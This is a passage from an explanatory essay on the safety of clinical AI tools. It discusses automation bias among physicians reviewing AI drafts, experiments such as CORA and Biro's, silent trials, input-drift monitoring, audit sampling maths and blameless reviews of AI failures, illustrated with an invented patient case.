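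The London figures also show that a doctor's willingness to sign a summary is a weak guarantee of its safety. Of the AI summaries, 92% were ready to sign with at most minor changes and 26% had a harm score of 3 or higher, so at least 18% were in both groups. For the clinicians' summaries, the overlap was at least 15%. A minor change may remove a serious risk, as adding "stop aspirin" would have done for Mrs Dunn, but the doctor can make that change only if they know the words are missing.

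For a receiver who can't see the record, AI-drafted summaries that average fewer errors than clinicians' summaries are a better basis for care. But a doctor who writes a summary from scratch has to think through the case, and may remember the aspirin if the family doctor phones with a question, whereas one who only approved a draft may never have known about it. Hospitals could lose this backup even as their summaries improve, and none of these comparisons measured it.

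### How one error comes to look like several sources

Clinicians often compare several documents when they doubt a fact. This works if the documents were written independently, but later notes often copy earlier ones. Doctors copied notes long before AI, and Small and colleagues list unedited copying among the habits that degrade medical notes. At NYU Langone, doctors keep a running summary of each stay that automatically fills part of the discharge summary. They are supposed to edit it before the patient leaves, but if they don't, a mistake from the second day goes into the discharge summary.

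An omission can become a false statement as it spreads between records. Mrs Dunn's discharge summary lists her anticoagulant but not her aspirin. Suppose her family doctor's practice copies that list into its own record as her current medicines. Later, an emergency department doctor checks the practice's list and writes that she "takes no other drugs that affect bleeding". This is false, but the discharge summary and the practice's list both appear to support it.

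A short calculation shows how misleading this agreement can be. Suppose that a share *p* of patients like Mrs Dunn take aspirin, and that a clinician who asks about medicines fails to discover it in a share *m* of those patients. If *n* clinicians have each asked separately and recorded no aspirin, the chance that the patient takes it anyway is:

*p* × *m*ⁿ / (*p* × *m*ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20% and *m* at 30%, one such record leaves a 7% chance that the patient takes aspirin. Three separate records reduce it to 0.7%. If two of the three are copies of the first, the chance is still 7%, so a doctor who mistakes them for separate checks will underestimate it tenfold.

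This mistake could be easier to make with language models. When a doctor pastes a paragraph from an old note, the identical wording is a clue that nobody asked the patient again. A model usually rewrites what it summarises, so old information can appear in new words under a new date. Ahmad and colleagues warn that small inaccuracies may persist or accumulate when clinicians reuse AI summaries in later documents, although they didn't measure how often this happens. If doctors paste parts of a draft summary into their daily notes, a tool that drafts a new summary every night could receive its own earlier mistakes as input.

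Copying also defeats the usual test for fabrications, which is to look for support in the record. If software later summarises Mrs Dunn's emergency visit, it can write that she takes no other drugs that affect bleeding and link the sentence to a note a doctor wrote. A reviewer who follows the link will find that the summary matches the note. The cardiologist's note would contradict it, but that note is in another hospital's system. Even if the first hospital corrects the omission in its discharge summary, the practice's list and the emergency note will stay wrong until someone corrects each of them.

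## Why reviewers miss errors they could have caught

Mrs Dunn's family doctor didn't have the information that would have shown that the summary was missing an instruction about aspirin. The junior doctor who signed the summary could have looked up that information but didn't.

Hospitals that rely on human review assume that people with the right information will use it consistently, but AHRQ warns that they don't always do so. Research on automation, much of it older than today's clinical AI, helps explain why.

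### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on these two related problems. Complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A junior doctor with six patients to discharge and a ringing phone will answer the phone instead of checking the draft summary, because the summary already looks finished.

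Automation bias can lead people who use imperfect decision aids to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the aid raised no alarm. A nurse who follows a wrong "urgent" label loses a few minutes, but leaving an urgent message until the next day because it has no such label could do the patient far more harm.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a colleague does not guarantee that errors will be caught.

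*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review with a focus on health care, defines the bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation. It reports that most studies found people performed better overall when they used decision support. But the software also introduces new errors, which people often fail to recognise.

Being busy only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even when people had a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the software's advice was complicated to check. They link the bias to the mental effort that a decision demands. A quiet office would therefore help the junior doctor only partly, because comparing a summary with a long hospital record is hard work even without interruptions.

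Some people look at the right information and still follow wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls this "looking-but-not-seeing", so a log of who opened which note doesn't show whether anyone checked it. The same article reports that people who checked more, for instance by viewing drug references, followed wrong advice less often. But attempts to make people check more, including training, prompts and deliberate exposure to the software's failures, had little success.

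### Why reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare

More accurate software tends to increase automation bias, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, so clinicians become less likely to catch the failures that remain. This can happen even to conscientious people. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches every error. On average, a doctor would spend 20 minutes checking to find each error if one draft in ten is wrong, but more than three hours if one in 100 is wrong.

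Checking will also come to seem like a waste of time, because the doctor rarely finds an error. If 1% of drafts contain an error, a doctor who reads 50 in a row has about a 61% chance of encountering none (0.99⁵⁰). People may stop questioning software that is much less reliable than this. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites research in which people became less likely to doubt automation once they perceived it as reliable at least 70% of the time.

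A more accurate tool can let fewer errors through even if reviewers trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 40 errors per 1,000 outputs get through. If a better tool is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch only 20% of its errors, eight get through. Even with no review, any tool with an error rate below 4% would let through fewer errors than the first one. These comparisons assume that the tools' errors are equally serious.

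The mistake would be to measure reviewers on the first tool and then count on them to catch 60% of the better tool's errors.

### Twenty physicians, four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each worked through 18 simulated patient messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

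- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address each error. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected them all. Review therefore reduced the share of faulty replies from 22% to about 15%.

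For each error, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the draft without any edits. Another four to eight edited the draft but still sent the error. This is direct evidence that clinicians can edit a draft without checking it, which was also suspected of the Taiwanese nurses, who changed most of their handoff drafts before confirming them.

Neither PcMED Project nor Medical Economics describes how much of each patient's record the physicians could see, but they probably didn't need the record to catch the two most dangerous errors. The child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, and a primary care physician can be expected to know those and the signs of a clot. The vaccination advice conflicted with current guidance, which a physician could know or look up. It is less clear whether they could have caught the misspelt medicine. Some typing errors are obvious, but others produce the name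 of a different drug, and then only the patient's medication list would reveal the mistake.

Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less alert to errors in the four bad ones. If so, reviewers could do even worse in a clinic where fewer than four in 18 drafts contain errors.

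Results may also be better in real clinics, because the experiment used simulated messages and a careless reply would hurt nobody. Clinicians at work seem choosier about drafts than the experiment might suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several live deployments in which clinicians used only 12% to 20% of drafts. In one, they sent just 2.6% with little or no editing. The 35% to 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often faulty drafts go out unedited in practice. But clinicians may ignore drafts because of their tone or length, so low use doesn't show that they would notice a missed blood clot.

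### What this implies for reviewers who see less

A simple way to combine the two failures is to split the detection rate *d* into two parts:

*d* = *a* × *u*

Here *a* is the share of errors that the reviewer has enough information to catch, and *u* is the chance that the reviewer uses that information. For the physicians in Biro's experiment, *a* was probably close to 1, and *u* was about one-third.

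In an earlier example, only 40 of 100 wrong outputs conflicted with information the reader had. A reader who used that information a third of the time would catch about 13 of the 100. Perfect attention would raise this to 40. Giving the same reader the whole record, with no change in attention, would raise it from 13 to 33. Making both improvements would help most, but a reader who has to search a long record may use less of it.

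These calculations are only illustrative. One experiment with four errors can't establish a general value for *u*, which may differ for people who know they see only part of the information. A family doctor who knows this might ask more questions than the physicians in Baltimore did, or might assume that the hospital had already done the checking.

### Training, experience and explanations

Physicians may miss errors because they haven't learned what kinds of mistakes language models make. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

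Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references, and about 70% used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Sound advice | Flawed advice in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
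|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the share of correct diagnoses in those cases fell by about twice as much, or 37 percentage points.

The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, which surely explains some of it. But no group worked without AI. A physician who received a flawed recommendation saw a wrong answer and also did not get the right one that the other group received. The difference between the groups combines both effects, and only the first is a failure to resist bad advice.

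The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show that training is useless. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. It does show that physicians were still vulnerable after a fairly long course that covered critical evaluation.

Clinical experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. All the radiologists could see the mammograms, so they had all the information in the images.

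Explanations may not fully protect clinicians from an AI's errors, even though they could show why a recommendation is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a randomised study with written cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that recommendations from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Such explanations typically highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. A clinician can see that a model used a sensible part of an X-ray without being able to tell whether it drew the right conclusion.

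Results outside these experiments look milder. In a pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 of 5,264 readings (9.1%). Accuracy got worse in 32 readings (0.6%), and only 12 of those (0.2% of all readings) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. This is good evidence that the tool helped pathologists, but weaker evidence that they resisted its mistakes, because the 0.2% also depends on how often the tool was wrong.

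*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers checked whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, so the physicians evidently kept writing their own. But if the chatbot had no detectable effect on the notes, the trial can't show how physicians would handle a wrong assessment that they did take into account.

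### Measuring appropriate reliance

Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. Overall accuracy can't distinguish ignoring good advice from automation bias, because physicians who reject all advice and physicians who accept all of it are scored on the same scale.

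Appropriate reliance means following an output when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires knowing what the physician would have decided alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, therefore asked physicians to answer each question before and after seeing the AI's answer, and used two measures:

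- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept their own answer.

Ideally, the scores for AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 100%. A physician who always accepted the AI's answer would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who never changed their mind would score the reverse. Cases where the physician and the AI gave the same answer don't count, since relying on the AI couldn't change the outcome.

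### The CORA experiment

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease. It searches a library for relevant passages and searches again if they are insufficient. A language model then writes an answer from the best passages, and CORA shows the answer with the passages it cites. Hospitals often regard such citations as the main protection against a language model's mistakes because they assume readers will check the sources.

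Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. They were told to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

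With CORA's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Both reliance measures came out at about 64%, but they depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
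|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a passage supported the wrong one. They often failed to notice that a passage about the right disease and the right drug didn't settle the question.

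Physicians had good reason to give weight to apparent support. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. The table includes only cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. When the physician saw support in these cases, switching to CORA's answer was the right choice in 121 of 144 (84%).

The physicians would have scored higher by agreeing with CORA every time, but they would have caught none of its errors. The reported counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. That is about a third, close to the share in Biro's experiment, although the tasks were so different that the match may be a coincidence.

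Based on this experiment, a hospital that wants the best average results might ask its doctors to defer more, but one that wants a final check for errors should care mostly about self-reliance, and particularly about the 35%.

That 35% comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The 92% comes from 25 decisions, with an interval of 79% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

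Its cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Each physician judged how well the citations supported CORA's answer after seeing that answer. Physicians who were unsure of their own answers may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. If so, removing the citation might change little. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. This suggests that citations have an effect of their own, but the participants were not experts and reported only how much they trusted the answers.

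The 12-point gain in accuracy needs similar caution. Every physician had a second attempt at each question, so some of the gain may come from thinking twice. No group received CORA's answers without citations or had time to reconsider with a textbook. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA's search had found sufficient evidence, fewer than half of their original collection.

### Links to the patient's record

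CORA cited clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, so a physician checking a citation had to decide whether a general statement settled a particular case. A link in a discharge summary leads to a note about the patient, which is often easier to check. If the summary says "moderately narrowed heart valve" and the linked cardiology note says "severe", the reader only has to compare two words. For errors like this, links to the record may work much better than CORA's citations did.

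A source that is on topic but doesn't support the claim can still mislead a reviewer. Suppose Mrs Dunn's summary had said "continue aspirin" and linked to the cardiologist's note, which says to stop it. A doctor who opened the link, saw "aspirin" highlighted and moved on would feel that they had checked. A link to an outdated note can mislead similarly.

Source links don't directly help reviewers find omissions, and they may even hide them, because a page where every statement has a source can easily look complete.

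### What checking costs

Careful review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Reviewers of dictated text have an advantage over most readers of a summary because a mistranscribed phrase often makes no sense in its sentence.

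Editing drafts also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, so 30 drafts would take two and a quarter hours. In one of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with AI-drafted replies spent longer reading messages, took no less time to reply and sent longer answers. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) raises the same concern about a large rural health system.

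Fully checking a discharge summary would take much longer. If a summary contains 40 statements and a doctor can trace each one to the record in 20 seconds, checking them all would take more than 13 minutes. The Stanford physicians spent nearly eight minutes in total on a typical summary. Looking for omissions would take even longer.

The more thoroughly doctors check an AI-written summary, the less time the software saves them. If a thorough review takes as long as writing the summary, doctors who are required to do one save no time at all. Many will understandably do a lighter review and click "approve", so the safeguard described in the policy will hardly exist in practice.

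Better design can make each check quicker. A summary could show the original sentence beside each important claim, so that reviewers don't have to open the note and search it. Highlighting also reduces how much they have to read, but it can steer them towards the software's conclusion. Chanda and colleagues reduced this risk by having the model choose which sentences to highlight without access to CORA's answer.

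Software can also direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and traffic light that the researchers derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

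This is more encouraging than earlier results from prompts and training, perhaps because the light shows physicians where to look instead of reminding them to check everything. But the group received both aids together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

By a rough calculation, such a light could help a doctor correct more errors but leave some drafts unread. Suppose a doctor has one hour to review 60 drafts, six of which are wrong. If the doctor spends a minute on each and catches a third of the errors, the doctor corrects two. Now suppose a light marks 12 of the drafts, including four of the wrong ones, and spending five minutes on each catches 80% of errors. The doctor then corrects about three in the same hour, but has no time left for the drafts with a green light, so the two wrong ones among them go out unread.

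The light also helps only if whatever sets it can detect the error. The cases in the trial were short texts, so other language models could work from the same facts as the physicians. A model that rated Mrs Dunn's summary without the cardiologist's note would have given it a green light.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Another option is to have clinicians commit to their own view before the software shows its answer, so that they have a view the output can contradict.

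In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then consulted the AI and could revise what they had written.

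Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they decided first and 85% when they saw the AI first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment.

The trial did not test how well physicians catch the AI's errors, and the researchers planted none, so the result does not show that deciding first is worse for that purpose. The AI alone scored well above the physicians, so anything that drew them towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. An order that helps physicians follow a good AI could easily make it harder for them to reject its answers when they are wrong.

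Some physicians in the trial did worse after consulting the AI, even though they had decided on an answer first. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians in the CORA experiment also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A physician who has already answered has a reason to check again if the AI's answer differs, but must still decide which answer to keep.

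Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was supposed to ignore them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's agreement is weak evidence if it has already seen the physician's answer. A hospital that wants an independent opinion should record the clinician's view somewhere the model can't read it.

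Physicians who decided first took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was about a minute and a half. That much extra time is acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but would roughly double the time the Taiwanese nurses spend on a handoff draft.

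How practical it is to judge a case before seeing the AI's output depends on the tool. A nurse can read a short message before looking at its label, but doing so for every message removes much of the reason for sorting them. A care manager can phone Mrs Dunn, decide how worried to be and write that down before opening the risk score, so any concern is already on record if the score is low.

Before reading Mrs Dunn's summary, a family doctor who has never seen the hospital record could still list what a summary for someone newly on an anticoagulant should contain, such as the reason for the drug, the date of the next blood test and any medicines to stop. The doctor can then notice that the summary doesn't mention stopped medicines, and could call the hospital or Mrs Dunn to find out whether there were any.

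## What can stand in for seeing the data

A family doctor who phones the hospital can fill a gap in one patient's summary. The hospital can find out how often such gaps occur, because it holds the records, the software's outputs and, eventually, some of the outcomes. Most clinicians could not collect that evidence on their own, but they could use the results.

### Running the tool before anyone relies on it

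In a silent trial, software runs on live patient data but the people caring for those patients don't see its output. Michigan's infection model and Mass General Brigham's sepsis score both went through one. The software receives that day's data as delivered, including any gaps, and its output can't affect what happens to the patients. In live use, by contrast, an alert that leads a nurse to prevent a deterioration is counted as a false alarm.

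Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe silent trials of 12 models at Stanford Health Care, where live performance differed from the estimates on old data. They explain that a silent trial can expose a broken link between the record system and a model's inputs, which is what happened with Mrs Dunn's haemoglobin. It can also expose a faulty choice of training patients, for instance when developers exclude patients based on information that doesn't exist yet when the model has to make its prediction.

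Someone still has to look for these faults. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value, but far fewer checked outputs against what was clinically true at the time. There are no formal guidelines for these trials. Melissa McCradden leads a project to write some and would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

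Local validation, or testing a tool on a hospital's own patients, also depends on choosing the right measure. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted readmission for heart failure. Its AUROC passed the usual standard, but the oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct, and most were wrong. As with the sepsis alerts, many wrong flags may be acceptable if each one prompts only a quick check.

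A silent trial can't show how clinicians will use the output, because they never see it. A tool could pass the trial and still produce the automation bias found in the experiments with physicians.

### The kidney model at Stanford's children's hospital

Outcomes can take a long time to appear, so hospitals also need earlier signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model*, Morse, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested three possible signs at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital.

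The model was a logistic regression that estimated a child's risk of chronic kidney disease 3 to 12 months after a hospital stay. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common in very ill children and can lead to lasting disease. There are too few children's kidney specialists to follow up every case, so the hospital wanted to identify the children at highest risk.

| | Historical data | Silent trial |
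|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2014 to August 2018 | April to September 2019 |
| Admissions | 4,879 | 1,270 |
| Children with acute kidney injury | 37.7% | 19.1% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The researchers could calculate the 0.63 only after a year of follow-up. The three early signs needed no outcomes:

- They compared each of the model's 75 inputs between the two periods, and 66 differed significantly.
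- They trained a second model, called a membership model, to tell from a child's inputs which period the child came from. If the two groups had been alike, it could only have guessed, with an AUROC of 0.5. It reached 0.71.
- They compared the spread of risk scores in the two periods, which also differed significantly.

The data for all three comparisons were ready on 1 October 2019, but the outcomes were not ready until 1 October 2020. A hospital that had gone live without checking the inputs could have spent a year using a much weaker model than it expected.

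The evidence for the fall in accuracy is limited because only 380 of the 1,270 admissions had usable outcomes. Of these, 20 children had developed chronic kidney disease and 360 had not. The other 890 had too few follow-up tests, often because the children received later care elsewhere. The fall was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but a standard approximation based on these counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the live AUROC of roughly 0.50 to 0.76. The model may have been anywhere from close to useless to only slightly worse than expected.

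The 66 shifted inputs are also less alarming than they sound. The developers derived all 75 inputs from 11 items of data, and 48 of the inputs described whether a child had acute kidney injury or how severe it was. Once that injury became half as common, 46 of those 48 shifted together.

Morse and colleagues suggest that better prevention may partly explain the drop in kidney injuries. The choice of patients probably contributed too. The historical data included only children with at least two kidney tests in the follow-up period. Nobody could have applied that rule in the silent trial on the day a child went home, because those tests had not happened yet, and 70% of the children in the trial later lacked enough follow-up data. Doctors are more likely to order later tests for children who have had a kidney injury, so the historical group would have had a higher rate of injury even if nothing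 had changed at the hospital. This looks like the second fault that Corbin and colleagues describe.

It also makes the warnings harder to link to the fall in accuracy. The warnings compared the historical children with all 1,270 new ones, while the 0.63 came only from the 380 with follow-up. The inputs for those 380 might have differed much less from the historical ones.

The study covers one model, whose inputs shifted and whose accuracy fell. It can't show how often inputs shift without accuracy falling, so it gives no false-alarm rate for the warnings. The researchers acknowledge this limit and decline to recommend a threshold for re-evaluating a model. A sensible response to such a warning would be to investigate before switching the model off.

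### Monitoring the inputs after launch

Hospitals can keep making these comparisons once a tool is live, to catch faults in the data path as well as changes in patients. Whether the comparisons would catch the fault in Mrs Dunn's case depends on how the hospital groups the data. Suppose haemoglobin is normally missing for 10% of patients, and results from her local laboratory, which tests 2% of patients, stop reaching the model. The overall share missing rises to about 12%, which is easy to dismiss. A separate chart for each laboratory would show that no results from hers were getting through.

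Tracking more inputs also produces more false warnings. If a hospital tests 75 inputs every week and treats any result with *p* below 0.05 as a warning, it can expect almost four false warnings a week when nothing has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a framework of formal hypothesis tests for this monitoring. It lists two open problems: what to do when few outcomes are available, and how to identify which group of patients a change affects.

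Somebody also has to act on a warning. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care now uses, which has three parts:

- System integrity covers whether the software is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes to other hospital systems have disrupted it.
- Performance covers whether the tool stays accurate as medical practice, and therefore its input data, changes.
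- Impact covers whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients.

Each monitoring plan names the measures, the dates for reviewing them, the person responsible and the action to take if a measure changes. Mrs Dunn's case shows why a hospital needs to monitor system integrity, accuracy and benefit to patients. A check of system integrity might find the unmapped laboratory code, but it would miss a badly chosen triage cutoff because the software would still run normally. An accurate tool could still do no good if nobody had time to phone the patients it flagged.

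### How many routine messages to read

None of this monitoring finds the urgent messages in a triage tool's routine queue. To estimate how many there are, someone has to read a random sample. In the invented clinic with 10,000 messages, 20 of the 9,036 routine messages were urgent. If a share *p* of messages is urgent, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

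| Routine messages read | Chance of finding at least one urgent message |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 300 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 1,350 | 95% |

(The formula treats the queue as a continuing stream. If the clinic samples from a fixed pile of 9,036 without reading any message twice, about 1,260 are enough.)

A manager who reads 100 routine messages and finds nothing wrong will probably feel reassured, but a sample of that size would contain no urgent messages four times in five, even with all 20 in the queue. Reading 1,350 messages at one a minute takes more than 22 hours.

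Finding one missed message is also much easier than measuring how many there are. A sample of 1,350 would contain three missed messages on average. If the clinic found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed in the whole queue would be about 4 to 59. Since the software correctly flagged 180, its sensitivity could be between 75% and 98%. The clinic could not tell whether the software was using the original cutoff or the stricter one that missed 50.

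Clinics can find more missed urgent messages for the same amount of reading by concentrating on those that scored just below the cutoff. Suppose that 15 of the 20 urgent messages are among the 1,000 highest-scoring routine ones. A random sample of 200 from that group then has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Mrs Dunn's message, which raised the urgency score but not enough, might well be in that group. The clinic would still need to sample the lower-scoring messages, because the software's worst mistakes are the urgent messages it scores as trivial.

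The 3/*n* rule applied earlier to Stanford's drafts also limits what an audit of discharge summaries can show. If auditors compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the full record and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. This assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they caught only a third, as the physicians reviewing drafted replies did, the rate could be as high as about 3%. Auditors therefore need enough time to check each summary against the record.

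### Overrides, edits and complaints

Hospitals already track easier measures, such as how often clinicians override a tool or edit its drafts. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests override rates as one indicator to monitor. These measures can show that staff find a tool annoying, but they are a poor guide to how many errors get through.

An override rate mixes three things: how often the tool is wrong, how often staff notice, and how often they object to correct outputs. In the earlier notation, the rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Two invented clinics can have the same rate for very different reasons:

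| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong (*e*) | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs that staff override (*d*) | 30% | 80% |
| Correct outputs that staff override (*f*) | 5% | 6% |
| Override rate | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Accepted outputs that are wrong | 7.6% | 0.4% |

A falling override rate could mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking. With a triage tool, staff can't override a flag that never appeared, so the rate doesn't measure missed flags. Edit counts are ambiguous too, because some physicians in Biro's experiment edited faulty drafts and still sent the errors. A random audit avoids these problems because it selects outputs whether or not anyone suspected an error.

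Written feedback explains more than a count does. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 comments on Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's software for turning recordings of visits into chart entries. One clinician reported that it had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced this to vague instructions about identifying speakers. After they rewrote the instructions and switched speech-recognition providers, such complaints fell sharply.

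The clinician could report that error because they had heard the conversation, unlike a doctor who received the note later.

Over three months, error reports fell from 79% of the comments to 30%. These percentages don't show how many notes contained errors, and users may also have tired of reporting them. The company's tests on a fixed set of 823 cases, for which clinicians had written marking criteria, are better evidence of improvement. The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions, and nearly all of the gain came when the team updated the underlying language models. Writing and checking the criteria took clinicians 919 hours.

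### Investigating a single failure

When somebody notices a failure, the hospital may be able to find the cause if it has kept the evidence. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, argue that existing systems are poor at finding causes. Monitoring can detect that a model has become less accurate overall, but it rarely explains one patient's case. Ordinary safety reports describe the harm but often leave out what the software received, what it displayed and which version was running.

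They propose a blameless review, modelled on the meetings in which surgeons discuss deaths and complications. Reviewers classify each case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. For Mrs Dunn's risk score, the trigger would be a result from a laboratory whose code had no match. The mechanism would be the software filling in an average haemoglobin, and the effect on care would be a reassuring score of 12%. The corrective action might be to have the software display a warning when a code has no match.

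The reviewers could tell whether the model had received Mrs Dunn's low haemoglobin result only if the hospital had saved the model's inputs at the time. Anyone who opened her record a month later would see the result in its proper place, and might conclude that the model had received it and given it little weight. The Stanford system that Corbin and colleagues describe stores each prediction with its inputs and the time, which would show whether the result was included.

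The review method has had little testing. Two clinicians classified five illustrative medication cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials suggest that both helped design the method. The reviews also depend on someone reporting the case, which is unlikely if the patient goes to a different hospital.

### Software that checks the record

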